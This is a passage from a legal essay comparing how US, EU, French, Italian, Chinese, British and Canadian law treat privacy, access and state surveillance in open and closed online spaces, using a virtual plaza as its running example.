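Robert Konop, a pilot at Hawaiian Airlines, ran a website that criticised his employer and his union. He made a list of people, mostly fellow pilots, who could log in with a password after accepting terms that barred management. A vice-president of the airline logged in using the names of two pilots on the list, with their permission.

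In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the Ninth Circuit found no interception, because the vice-president had read stored pages rather than capturing them in transit. But it revived the claim under the Stored Communications Act, which lets a "user" of a service authorise someone else to see messages meant for that user. There was no evidence that one of the two pilots had ever used the site, and the other may have used it, but it was unclear when. At that stage of the case the court had to read the facts in Konop's favour, so it assumed that neither pilot was yet a user when he lent his name, and therefore that neither could authorise the vice-president's access.

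In *Snow v. DirecTV* (2006), the Eleventh Circuit considered a much weaker barrier. Michael Snow ran an online support group for people being sued by companies, and DirecTV, a satellite television company, was suing many people at the time. Visitors had to register, choose a password and confirm that they had nothing to do with DirecTV. The company's employees and lawyers registered anyway. The court dismissed the case because anybody could have done the same, and it described the terms as self-screening. It added that a simple statement that Snow screened the people who registered might have been enough to avoid dismissal.

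*Snow* draws the line almost where recital 14 does. A space is open if the system gives everyone an account, but closed if a person selects who gets in. Konop's site shows that this selection can happen in advance, because its login was automatic but relied on a list he had already written.

On this test, a firm that registers automated accounts to read text chat in the open plaza breaks neither statute. Voice chat may be treated differently, because the exemption covers "electronic communications", which exclude the human voice carried over a wire or cable. A listener in the crowd could argue that the speaker was addressing him, which would make him a party to the conversation and free to record it under federal law, but a company that tapped the audio on its way to the servers could not make that argument.

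The test protects a closed space against strangers better than against its own members. In *Ehling v. Monmouth-Ocean Hospital* (2013), a federal court in New Jersey held that the Stored Communications Act covered a nurse's Facebook posts, which only her friends could see. She still lost because a colleague who was her Facebook friend had given management screenshots unprompted. Similarly, the law treats an instance that admits only approved visitors as closed until one of them decides to share what they hear.

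### Gates up or down

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. It matters here mostly for outside collectors, because an operator may try to use it against anyone who gathers data in its world without permission.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money offered in an FBI sting. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that this was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was allowed to access the database, even though his purpose was corrupt. Justice Barrett described the question as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or an area within it.

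The Ninth Circuit applied this to open websites in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ, the data company that had earlier tried to rely on *PruneYard*, copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. LinkedIn sent it a letter telling it to stop. The court upheld a preliminary order protecting hiQ because anyone with a web browser could see the profiles, so the letter probably didn't make the copying unauthorized.

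The court distinguished its own ruling in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which found a violation where a company kept collecting data from behind Facebook's login after Facebook told it to stop. A free account therefore seems to count as a barrier under the hacking law, although *Snow* does not treat it as one under the Stored Communications Act. If our operator bans a collector's accounts and the collector comes back with new ones, the collector might be free to read the text chat under the Stored Communications Act but liable under the hacking law for entering the plaza.

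In a footnote in *Van Buren*, Barrett left open whether only technical barriers can be gates or whether contracts and policies can be too. It is also unclear whether an unpublished web address counts as a gate. Andrew Auernheimer and an associate collected about 114,000 email addresses from AT&T by guessing web addresses that the company had never published. A jury convicted Auernheimer in 2012, but an appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The court did not rule on whether an unpublished address is a barrier to access.

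When a site is open to the public, its users still have other legal duties. hiQ's lawsuit against LinkedIn ended in December 2022 with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ, after the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

### What a person has made public

Article 9 of the GDPR bans companies from processing especially sensitive data, such as data about health, political opinions or trade union membership, unless an exception applies. One exception, Article 9(2)(e), covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". This exception depends on what the person intended, and the design of the space is only evidence of that intent.

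In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered Meta's practice of combining Facebook accounts with data about people's visits to other websites and apps, which the German competition authority had prohibited. Visits to some of these, such as dating apps, reveal sensitive facts. The Court held that visiting such a site doesn't make data about the visit public. Typing information into the site or pressing a "like" button makes that information public only if the person has explicitly chosen beforehand to make it accessible to an unlimited number of people. Privacy settings can show that choice if the person selected them "with full knowledge of the facts".

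In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a panel discussion in Vienna in 2019. The public could get tickets, and the organisers streamed the event. The Court of Justice thought he might well have made that fact manifestly public, and left the Austrian court to decide. But his statement did not allow Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, collected from outside apps and websites, to show him personalised advertising.

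The woman on the bench is a good test case because her speech about a strike is likely to reveal something about her union membership. She clearly chose to speak to strangers in a space that anyone could join. The two friends at the edge of the plaza may be talking about the same strike vote, but they haven't chosen an audience. A passing avatar may hear them because the operator's default setting carries voices ten metres.

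The EDPB's 2021 guidelines on social media targeting list the default settings and whether a reader needs an account among the relevant factors. Requiring a free account, which the court in *Snow* dismissed, therefore helps the friends somewhat under the GDPR.

The exception covers only what the speaker disclosed about herself. If she reveals that a colleague is ill, the colleague hasn't made that public. The exception also lifts only the special ban on sensitive data, so the operator still needs an ordinary lawful basis, which Clearview lacked.

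A rule that depends on each speaker's choice is the most protective of these tests and the hardest to automate. Software transcribing the plaza picks up everyone at once and can't determine who meant to be overheard. An operator could make this easier by asking people to choose between talking to everyone and talking to those nearby, and recording the choice, but that would also create a record of who wanted privacy.

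### Insults, harassment and public order

Criminal courts had to answer the question directly, because some offences require a public setting.

In a case that reached the French Court of Cassation in April 2013, an employer had sued a former employee over her social media posts. One asked for a law to exterminate annoying female bosses like hers. In France, insulting someone publicly is a more serious offence than doing so privately. The court held that the posts were not public insults, because she had approved everyone who could read them, and those readers were very few and formed a "community of interest". It sent part of the case back because the lower court should have considered the private offence, which carries a fine of up to €38.

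In 2018 the French court's labour chamber took a similar view of insults in a closed Facebook group with 14 approved members, which it treated as a private conversation. Neither ruling gives a maximum size. The 3,000 approved members of a union share an interest but are not very few, and the French test doesn't settle whether the shared interest or the number of members should decide.

In 2014, Italy's Court of Cassation considered the case of a man accused of harassing a female colleague with crude sexual remarks, partly through Facebook. The offence, in a criminal code from 1930, requires harassment by telephone, in a public place or in a place open to the public. The judges described Facebook as an "immaterial square" that allows an indeterminate number of visits. They accepted that the legislature could not have imagined it, but saw nothing in the wording that excluded a virtual place.

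The AI Act reaches the opposite result because its definition includes the word "physical". The Italian reading makes sense from the victim's point of view, since an avatar who follows a woman round a plaza making such remarks does something close to what the code was meant to prohibit. The objection is that criminal law is supposed to warn people in advance, and courts weaken that warning when they stretch an old word to fit new conduct.

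China has stretched an offence about public places to cover online speech. Article 293 of its criminal law punishes "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", which includes causing serious disorder in a public place. In September 2013 the country's highest court and its chief prosecution office issued a joint interpretation that applies the offence to people who spread information online that they made up or know to be false, if this causes serious disorder. The criminal law refers to order in a "public place", but the interpretation refers only to "public order". Some Chinese scholars objected that a public place is somewhere people can physically go, and that the change in wording had created a new offence.

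The first well-known defendant was Qin Zhihui, a blogger who falsely claimed, among other things, that the government paid a huge sum to a foreign victim of a train crash. In April 2014 a Beijing court sentenced him to three years for defamation and picking quarrels. In December 2020 a Shanghai court jailed Zhang Zhan for four years for picking quarrels, after she posted critical reports from Wuhan early in the pandemic.

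The Chinese rule covers information networks in general, so access conditions hardly matter except at the margin, where a local network must be open to the public. The test is how much disorder followed, which the authorities have great latitude to decide. For defamation, the same interpretation uses numerical thresholds instead, and 5,000 views or 500 reposts can make a false post serious enough to prosecute.

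If the woman on the bench were in China, calling the plaza public would help the state prosecute her for a rumour about the warehouse. It would not give her a right to speak or limit police software. The Italian reasoning also extends state power, but the Italian offence requires that the accused harassed someone, whereas the Chinese one can be committed without a victim.

### The four ways in, compared

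In this table, "open" means the test treats the space, or what people disclose there, as public. Entries marked "probably" are predictions, because no leading ruling covers that combination.

| Test | Password given to chosen people | Free account for anyone | Invite link that admits anyone | Approval by a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Probably closed | Open | Open if the link is public; closed on the strict reading | Closed; perhaps open on the functional reading if nobody is ever refused |
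| US Stored Communications Act (text) | Closed, but members can share what they see | Open (*Snow*) | Probably open if the link is public | Closed, but members can share what they see |
| US hacking law | Gate down without the password | Gate down until you register, then up unless the operator bans you | Unsettled | Gate down until the host says yes |
| GDPR, "manifestly made public" | Probably closed | Open only for people who knowingly chose an unlimited audience | As for a free account, but harder to prove | Probably closed |
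| French insult law | Probably closed if the group is small and shares an interest | Probably open | Probably open if strangers use it | Closed if the group is small and shares an interest |
| Italian harassment law | Probably closed | Open | Probably open | Probably closed |
| Chinese public order law | Not decisive | Not decisive | Not decisive | Not decisive |

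## When the state may watch people in open online spaces

The officer in the default outfit entered the plaza with a free account, as everyone else did. American courts usually ask whether any member of the public could have seen and heard the same things from the same spot. They developed that rule partly in cases about shops, and it fits a virtual world fairly well as long as only one officer is watching.

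### What a customer could see

In May 1981 a plain-clothes detective walked into an adult bookshop in Hyattsville, Maryland, browsed for several minutes and bought two magazines with a marked $50 bill. He showed them to two colleagues waiting nearby. The three agreed that the magazines were obscene, went back in, arrested the clerk and took the $50 out of the till without returning the change.

In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a detective had not conducted a search, because the shop displayed its goods to every customer and society does not protect a shopkeeper's hope that no customer is a police officer. The detective's plan to get back the money he paid did not matter, because the justices considered his actions rather than his intentions.

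The police had lost an earlier bookshop case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lo-Ji Sales, Inc. v. New York* (1979). After an investigator bought two films from the shop and a town judge found them obscene, the judge signed a warrant that named those films and left a blank for anything else he might judge obscene on the spot. Eleven officials, including the judge, spent nearly six hours in the shop. The judge watched films in the coin-operated booths without paying and had officers take the plastic wrappers off magazines. The officials seized 397 magazines and 431 reels of film, and the warrant grew from two pages to 16. Police also asked people who came in for identification and wrote down their names, and none of those people stayed long.

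The Court unanimously held that a shop does not consent to "wholesale searches and seizures" by inviting the public in. It rejected New York's argument that a shop can't expect privacy for goods it displays to the public, and noted that the judge had not looked at the goods as a customer would.

Under these two rulings, an officer with an ordinary account may stand in the plaza, read the notices and listen to whoever is within earshot. His legal position is weaker if the operator gives him an invisible avatar or lets him hear conversations in an instance he hasn't entered. Customers don't get that kind of access, so he would be like the judge who skipped the coin slot.

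Suppose the police replace him with software that runs fifty avatars, spaced so that together they hear every conversation in the plaza. The software transcribes everything and files it by account name. The government would say that each avatar hears only what any visitor in its place could hear, and that an officer with a good memory isn't conducting a search. The people in the plaza would answer that no visitor can be in fifty places at once.

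The bookshop cases don't decide between them. *Lo-Ji* mainly concerned officials who carried off a shop's stock on a defective warrant, so its language about wholesale searches is only suggestive when applied to software that takes nothing away. The list of names taken at the door is a closer match, since the software would compile the same list without visitors knowing.

### Friends who turn out to be police

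A private instance doesn't help much if the host lets the police in by mistake. In *U.S. v. Meregildo* (2012), in a federal trial court in Manhattan, Melvin Colon had let only his Facebook friends see certain posts, some of which threatened rival gang members. One friend was cooperating with the government and showed investigators the posts, which they used to get a warrant for the rest of the account. Judge William Pauley accepted that strict privacy settings might earn constitutional protection. But he found that Colon had no right to expect his friends to keep his secrets, and that the more friends Colon had, the more likely it was that one would pass the posts on.

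Colon's friend was a real one, but in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Averyk Carrasquillo* (2022), the friend was Joseph Connolly, a Boston police officer who had set up a Snapchat account under a made-up name. He sent a request to a private account called "Frio Fresh", and its owner accepted. The owner later posted a video which, according to Justia's *Commonwealth v. Carrasquillo*, showed someone from the chest down holding what appeared to be a firearm. Connolly recorded it, and officers arrested Carrasquillo on gun charges.

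The judges looked at what Carrasquillo had done and did not adopt either side's general rule. The defence had argued that a private account always carries a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the prosecution had argued that nothing posted on social media ever does. Techdirt's *Massachusetts Court Says No Expectation Of Privacy In Social Media Posts* (2022) shows that the judges declined to adopt either rule because the technology was new. The Dorchester Reporter's *Court ok's seizure of gun that officer first saw on Snapchat video* explains that Carrasquillo had some claim to privacy, because Snapchat posts disappear and he had chosen the private setting, but he lost it by accepting a stranger with an invented name and the default icon.

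This makes the host responsible for checking visitors. If the friends at the edge of our plaza move to an instance where one of them approves every visitor, they keep a fair claim to privacy only if she checks whom she is approving. That is a lot to ask in a world where most people use invented names and many never change their default outfit. The police would have a harder case to make if an officer copied the name and avatar of somebody she knew, because she would have tried to check and the police would have deceived her.

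Massachusetts courts have also considered whom the police choose to befriend online. *Racial Bias Inferred From Use of “Nonwhite” Snapchat Username*, a legal update for the state's police, covers *Commonwealth v. Rodriguez* (2025). A detective in the Lowell gang unit had given his fake account a "nonwhite" name and cartoon portrait. He sent friend requests to the friends of other undercover accounts and followed up on posts that suggested a crime. The court inferred racial bias from the choice of persona, although the detective did not know who the defendant was when their accounts connected. Equality law can therefore limit undercover accounts that privacy law allows.

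The method also needs very little manpower. In a brief in another Massachusetts case, the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024) argued that social media lets police departments investigate whole communities cheaply without suspecting anyone in particular. The brief takes a side, but the same point about cost eventually persuaded the Supreme Court.

### The cost of following people

The police could always follow somebody down a street. Doing it for weeks took a team of officers, so it was rare, and people came to rely on that. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), where officers had put a GPS tracker on a car, five justices thought that long-term tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, even though the car was on public roads.

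The Court made that view a holding in *Carpenter* (2018). Police suspected Timothy Carpenter of a string of Radio Shack robberies and ordered phone companies to hand over records of the towers his phone had used. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It noted that the records covered everybody who carried a phone, so officers could pick a suspect afterwards and reconstruct his movements at almost no cost. The records were crude by later standards. They located Carpenter about 100 times a day, each time to within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles.

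In 2021 a federal appeals court applied *Carpenter*, a case about a company's records, to surveillance that the police had arranged themselves. A company under contract with Baltimore's police had used money from a private philanthropy to fly planes over the city for up to 12 hours a day, photographing most of its streets every second. People appeared only as dots, but analysts could follow a dot from a crime scene and compare it with street camera footage, and the company kept the pictures for 45 days. The judges held, eight to seven, that this was probably a search because it let the police work out individuals' movements over weeks, even though anyone on the ground or in a passing plane could have seen any single moment of them.

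The Baltimore ruling is the closest precedent for the fifty avatars. As in Baltimore, the software would record everyone in an open place, keep the record and let officers review it later. It would arguably be more intrusive, because it would also capture account names and what people say, while the Baltimore footage showed people only as dots. But the ruling binds only federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, and seven of the 15 judges disagreed with it.

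### *Chatrie* and the two-hour window

The tracking in all these cases lasted at least several days, but in *Chatrie* (29 June 2026), the credit union case, it lasted two hours. The robber had taken $195,000 at gunpoint in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. Witness accounts and camera footage suggested he had been talking on a phone beforehand. The police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were in a given area at a given time. Theirs covered a circle with a 150-metre radius around the credit union.

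Google first gave police anonymous records for 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. Officers chose nine and received two hours of each person's movements, inside and outside the circle. They then chose three and received their names, including Okello Chatrie's. The records came from Location History, a Google feature that more than 500 million people had switched on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within some 20 metres, and could show which floor the phone was on.

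The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that obtaining these records was a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed for his own reasons.

The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little about anybody's life. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer reveals a lot, and that a short period is enough to find out who attended a political rally. She also denied that the police must collect a minimum amount of information before the Fourth Amendment applies. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the hall rug has still searched the house, and the FBI's recordings in *Katz* lasted only 18 minutes.

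More importantly, she argued that when officers can choose with hindsight any two hours from a database that covers everyone all the time, the time limit helps them find what they want and does little to protect anybody else. She also thought a grace period would be unworkable, since nobody could say whether six hours was too long or when the period restarted.

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, the rule that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Court had applied it to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In *Carpenter* it refused to apply the doctrine to tower records, which phones produce automatically and which reveal far more. The government said Location History was different because users had to switch it on, and only about a third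 of account holders had.

Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly asked people to opt in and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. Google did not explain in the prompts how often it would record them or that the police might get the record. She also argued that almost everything people do on a phone, including email and photo storage, requires some kind of opt-in and leaves data with a company, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

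The ruling still allows geofence searches with a valid warrant, and the Court left the lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought its later stages were invalid because officers chose whom to examine more closely without going back to a judge. The officers had first asked for extra data and account details on all 19 people, and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. Jason Hong, a computer scientist interviewed in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026), calls the warrant requirement "a pretty low bar" because judges approve the great majority of applications.

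### The dissents

Justice Alito, in a dissent that Justices Thomas and Barrett joined in part, first objected to the ruling's timing. He thought it would not help Chatrie, because courts generally admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. He also argued that it would matter little in other geofence cases, because Google had moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and could no longer answer such warrants.

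On the substance, Alito compared Google to a travel agency that records a customer's trips in exchange for suggesting places to visit. In the 19th century, he argued, the authorities could have demanded those records without anyone calling it a search. He thought two hours of location data from around a credit union was very different from a week of someone's movements, and that the feature was plainly optional because most people did not use it. Barrett wrote separately that she accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

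Alito also asked where the new rule would stop. Bank records can show donations to a church or payments to a psychiatrist, yet the police still don't need a warrant for them. He wondered about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. The majority answered that location is unusually revealing and not really shared, which explains the result in *Chatrie* better than it settles the other cases. The ruling may also affect warrants that require Google to identify who searched for particular terms, according to *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a post on NC Criminal Law, a blog from the University of North Carolina's School of Government.

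### Would an avatar's movements count?

No court appears to have decided whether the police need a warrant for an operator's record of where avatars went, so the arguments on both sides are inferences from *Chatrie*. An operator has to track every avatar's position many times a second to draw the scene. If it keeps that data, the police could ask for every account that was within a set distance of the bench during the speech.

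That request would closely resemble a geofence. It would produce a list of people who came to hear a talk about a strike, which is close to Kagan's example of the political rally. A full log would also show which private instances those people visited afterwards and whom they met there, much as a phone's location history shows visits to houses and doctors' offices. Users must hand over this data to enter the world, and hardly any of them think of it as sharing.

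The government would have good replies. The holding in *Chatrie* concerns the location of phones, which go nearly everywhere their owners go. An avatar exists only while its owner is logged in, and nobody needs one to take part in modern life. Google's users also consulted Location History as a kind of diary, while players never see an operator's position logs. Where an avatar walks is part of the service the operator provides, so the log is more like a bank's record of a customer's transactions than a trail left by accident.

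The Court protected Carpenter's tower records even though he never saw them, which weakens the diary point. The point about necessity is stronger. It would be hard to call a game that someone plays twice a month indispensable, but much easier to say that of a virtual world where she works, studies or attends union meetings. Courts might also treat a snapshot of the open plaza differently from a log that follows people into private instances. Kagan gives some reason to doubt that distinction, since she held that whether something is a search does not depend on what it turns up.

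Gorsuch's vote could matter here, and he would approach the logs differently. He treated Location History as Chatrie's property because Google's terms called it the user's information and let Chatrie edit, export or delete it. Under his approach, players would have a weaker case if the operator gave them no such control over their movement logs.

The police may also be able to avoid the issue by buying the data. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Chatrie, says that data brokers collect location data from many apps and supply it to police. *Chatrie* concerned a company that had to comply with a warrant. A police force that buys logs on the open market could argue that, like the detective in *Macon*, it accepted an offer made to any customer. The people in the logs would answer that the broker is selling records of other people's movements, whereas the bookshop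 in *Macon* was selling its own magazines.

### Europe: collecting public information

The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, has held since *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000) that even public information falls under the right to private life when the state systematically collects and stores it. In *Catt v. United Kingdom* (2019), the police had kept notes on a peace campaigner in his nineties who had attended public demonstrations and had no record of violence. The Court accepted that the police had grounds to collect the notes, but not to keep them for so long without proper safeguards, especially as they revealed his political opinions. Notes on the speaker's strike talk would raise the same objection, even though she gave it to a crowd.

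In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the surveillance began online. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police who were monitoring the internet found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had used face recognition to identify him, and then live face recognition in the metro to find and arrest him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

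The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated a protester's rights to private life and free expression. Russian law set no real limits on when the police could use facial recognition or whom they could look for. The judges required the highest level of justification for using it live, and thought such use could not be justified against a peaceful protester whose offence was minor.

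Unlike the AI Act's definition of a publicly accessible space, the right to private life isn't limited to physical places, so the speaker in the plaza could rely on *Glukhin* if the police identified her by voice. The comparison isn't perfect, because Glukhin's face was on camera in a real train, and the Court stressed that biometric data is especially sensitive. If an officer only took notes, the case would be closer to *Catt*.

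### Repeated viewing in Britain

Since 2018, the Home Office's code of practice on covert surveillance has included a section on online activity, which gives British police fairly detailed guidance on looking at open profiles. Under the code, people who post openly have a reduced expectation of privacy but still have some, because they did not post for use in a covert investigation. This applies whether or not they used the privacy settings.

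Under the code, officers are unlikely to need approval for a quick look at a profile to see whether it is relevant. If they go back repeatedly, record what they find or build a picture of someone's habits and associations, they should consider an authorisation for directed surveillance. In the police, a senior officer grants this and must believe that the surveillance is necessary and proportionate. A judge isn't normally involved. The code also covers searches by contractors and software, so automating the visits doesn't remove the need for approval.

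An officer who passes through the plaza once needs no authorisation. If he returns every Tuesday to write down what the woman on the bench says, he probably does. However, the code has a gap for the fifty avatars. General monitoring for trends, outside any specific investigation, does not require authorisation until it leads officers to focus on particular people. Software that records everyone could therefore be used without authorisation because it does not target anyone in particular, although data protection and human rights law would still apply.

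The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 loosened the rules for the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. It created a category of bulk datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy. Whether a dataset qualifies depends on factors including the nature of the data, how far the people in it made it public or agreed to its publication, how widely known it is and whether others have already used it. The agencies wanted easier access to material such as news articles and online encyclopaedias, partly to train machine learning systems.

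A minister must approve a warrant for an ordinary bulk dataset, and a judicial commissioner must review that decision. For the new category, the head of an agency can authorise a dataset with a commissioner's approval. Once a commissioner has approved a whole class of datasets, the agency can add others of the same class without asking again. The speaker's own words in transcripts of an open plaza might qualify, since she made them public. But the transcripts also include the whispering friends, and the test applies to the dataset as a whole, so a careful commissioner would have reason to refuse.

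### Canada's list of factors

The most useful test for such mixed crowds comes from *R. v. Jarvis* (2019), a Canadian criminal case. Ryan Jarvis, an Ontario high school teacher, used a camera hidden in a pen to film female students, often focusing on their chests, in classrooms, hallways and other shared parts of the school. The offence of voyeurism requires circumstances that create a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Ontario Court of Appeal found that students in those places had none. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed and convicted him.

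Chief Justice Wagner wrote that privacy is not all or nothing, and listed nine factors that can bear on it:

1. the location;
2. whether the person was observing or recording;
3. whether the subject knew or consented;
4. how the person observed or recorded;
5. what the observation or recording captured;
6. any rules or policies that applied;
7. the relationship between the two people;
8. the purpose;
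9. the subject's personal attributes, such as being a child.

Location is only one factor, and a student who knows that others can see her in a corridor doesn't thereby accept a close-up video. If the same test applied to the plaza, an officer listening to a speech in the crowd would have little difficulty meeting it. Software that secretly records the two friends and analyses their voices would do badly on the factors of recording, consent, manner and content, even though they are sitting in the same open place.

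*Jarvis* interpreted an offence that private people commit, but Wagner drew on cases about police searches, so the reasoning should apply to state surveillance to some extent. Because it relies on a long list of factors, nobody can be sure of the result in advance. It also doesn't protect everyone the police deceive. Two months later, in *R. v. Mills*, the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had sent sexual messages to a police officer posing as a 14-year-old girl on Facebook. Most of the judges thought that an adult can't reasonably expect privacy in messages to a child he doesn't know.

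### Artificial undercover officers

In April 2025, 404 Media and *Wired* reported that a New York company, Massive Blue, was selling American police a product called Overwatch, which runs AI personas on social media and in text messages. The sample personas included a child for suspected traffickers to approach and a lonely, divorced woman interested in activism, intended for talking to protesters. In Arizona, Pinal County had signed a $360,000 contract, and Yuma County had tried the product for $10,000 but not renewed. The reporters found no known arrests resulting from Overwatch.

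Under *Macon* and *Carrasquillo*, police can probably use a fake persona to read whatever people show it after accepting it as a friend. Under American law, anyone who confides in another person takes the risk of betrayal, and a court may see no reason to treat a chatbot differently from the officer who deploys it. The counterargument is that this risk used to be small because a police department could afford only a few undercover officers, whereas software could befriend everyone who applauds the woman on the bench. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court took that kind of change in cost seriously when police tracked people's movements, but it has not done so for conversations.

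Under British law, officers need a separate authorisation to use a "covert human intelligence source", which the statute defines as a person who forms a relationship to obtain information secretly. A chatbot isn't a person, so it doesn't fit this definition. A force could treat the officer who runs the chatbot as the source, which would at least make somebody responsible for what it tells people.

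### Screening visa holders' posts

The US government has used AI to review open posts on a much larger scale in immigration. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department had begun a programme called "Catch and Revoke", which uses AI to help check tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas. Officials can then cancel visas.

In June 2025 the department told applicants for student and exchange visas to set their social media profiles to public, and in December it extended the instruction to skilled workers applying for H-1B visas and their families. An account that would be closed under the tests in *Snow* or the Digital Services Act therefore becomes open because the government asked for it. The GDPR's exception for public data would require the user to have freely chosen to address the world, which would be hard to show here.

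In October 2025 the United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security in federal court in New York, with EFF among their lawyers. They say the government monitors the posts of people who are lawfully in the country and punishes views it dislikes, and they ask the court to stop it. Their main claim rests on the First Amendment, because the Fourth Amendment offers little protection for public posts.

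The obvious defence is *Laird*, which bars suits over the mere feeling of being watched. The unions have a better answer to it than the plaintiff in that case, Arlo Tatum, had. The officials who read the posts can also cancel a visa, so members can point to a specific future harm. The unions also surveyed their members, and more than 60 per cent of the auto workers' respondents who knew about the programme said they had changed what they did online. That resembles the churches' evidence in *Presbyterian Church* that worshippers had stopped coming.

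## Terms of service, settings and what users expect

The visa applicants lost some privacy because a government told them to change a setting. An operator can try something similar by adding a clause to its terms of service that lets it record everything people say in the virtual world, analyse it and pass it to the police. The two friends at the edge of the plaza clicked "agree" on the operator's terms months ago.

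The clause could undermine both parts of the *Katz* test, which requires that the friends actually expect privacy and that society accepts their expectation as reasonable. Whether it does depends on what makes an expectation reasonable.

### Where an expectation of privacy comes from

The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978) that a legitimate expectation of privacy needs a source outside the Fourth Amendment, either in property law or in "understandings that are recognized and permitted by society". To find that source, judges have drawn on social custom and on a space's design, settings, notices and contracts.

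Courts give custom a lot of weight when they decide what privacy people can expect. In *Bond v. United States* (2000), a border agent walked through a bus in Texas squeezing the soft bags in the overhead racks, and felt a brick of methamphetamine in one of them. The Court held that this was a search because passengers expect other people to move their bags, but not to feel them for what is inside. There was no posted rule about this, so the justices relied on how people behave on buses. Custom also explains why an overnight guest can object to a police search of the host's home, although the guest owns nothing there. It is harder to use in a virtual world, where customs are new and most judges have never seen them.

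The phone booth's design helped Charles Katz claim privacy because it had a door, which he shut. If an operator builds virtual booths that block sound, people who step inside have a similar argument. Settings are weaker evidence of what users expect because the operator usually chose them. In *Carrasquillo*, the private setting on Snapchat gave some support to the account holder's privacy claim until the holder accepted a stranger's friend request. Under the GDPR, a user must have chosen a setting knowingly for it to show a wish to address the general public.

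Courts disagree most about how much weight to give notices and contracts. A company or a government can write one in an afternoon, whereas a custom takes many people and years to form.

### The circularity problem

In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a case about dialled phone numbers, Justice Blackmun imagined the government announcing on national television that it would now enter homes without warrants. People who heard this might stop expecting privacy at home, and the test, read literally, would no longer protect them. Blackmun wrote that courts would then have to ask what people ought to be able to expect.

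People's expectations of privacy depend partly on law and official practice, so a test based on those expectations may approve whatever the authorities already do. Lawyers call this the circularity problem. *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (2024), a conference presentation, divides it into six forms. In some, judges may mistake their own preferences for society's, or their rulings may shape the expectations the judges claim to find. In others, governments can lower expectations through more intrusive surveillance.

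An operator can have the same effect without wanting to help the police, if its lawyers write broad terms to protect it from its users and a prosecutor cites those terms years later.

In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), Kugler and Strahilevitz used surveys taken before and after *Riley v. California* (2014) to test how easily people's expectations of privacy change. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Riley* that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, and the ruling was widely reported. Expectations rose afterwards, but only among the 40 per cent of respondents who had heard of the decision. The rise had disappeared a year later, and expectations were still at their pre-*Riley* level after two years.

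If a famous ruling can't change people's expectations for as long as a year, a clause that hardly anyone opens probably can't either, though a banner that every visitor sees at every login might. Users' expectations of privacy will therefore probably survive the terms of service, but a judge could still hold that the friends gave up their privacy by clicking "agree", without considering what they expected.

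### Courts that enforce the small print

Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of the Fourth Amendment, found in *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights* (2024) that most courts to consider the question in the previous five years had treated terms of service as a contract that could give away constitutional rights. He thinks those courts were wrong.

In *Commonwealth v. Dunkins* (2021), police investigating a robbery of students in a dormitory at a private Pennsylvania college asked the network administrators which accounts had been logged in to the wifi there at the time. Dunkins's was the only one belonging to a male student who didn't live in the building. The state's highest court held that he had given up any claim to privacy in those records by accepting the college's computing policy, under which users should expect none.

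In *United States v. Adkinson* (2019), T-Mobile searched its own records after robberies at its shops, found one customer who had been near both, and gave the records to the FBI. The Seventh Circuit ruled against him for four reasons, including that he had consented in advance by accepting T-Mobile's terms. In *United States v. Stratton* (2017), about the closest of these cases to a virtual world, a federal court in Kansas took a similar view of Sony's terms for the PlayStation network.

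Kerr sorts the clauses in these cases into two kinds. "Rules-of-the-road" provisions set out what the company may do with people's data. Breach provisions list what users may not do, such as commit crimes through their accounts, and what the company may do in response. Courts have used both against defendants. Kerr concedes that the rulings are rather tentative. Most of the judges could have reached the same result another way, usually by holding that the company was a private party acting on its own.

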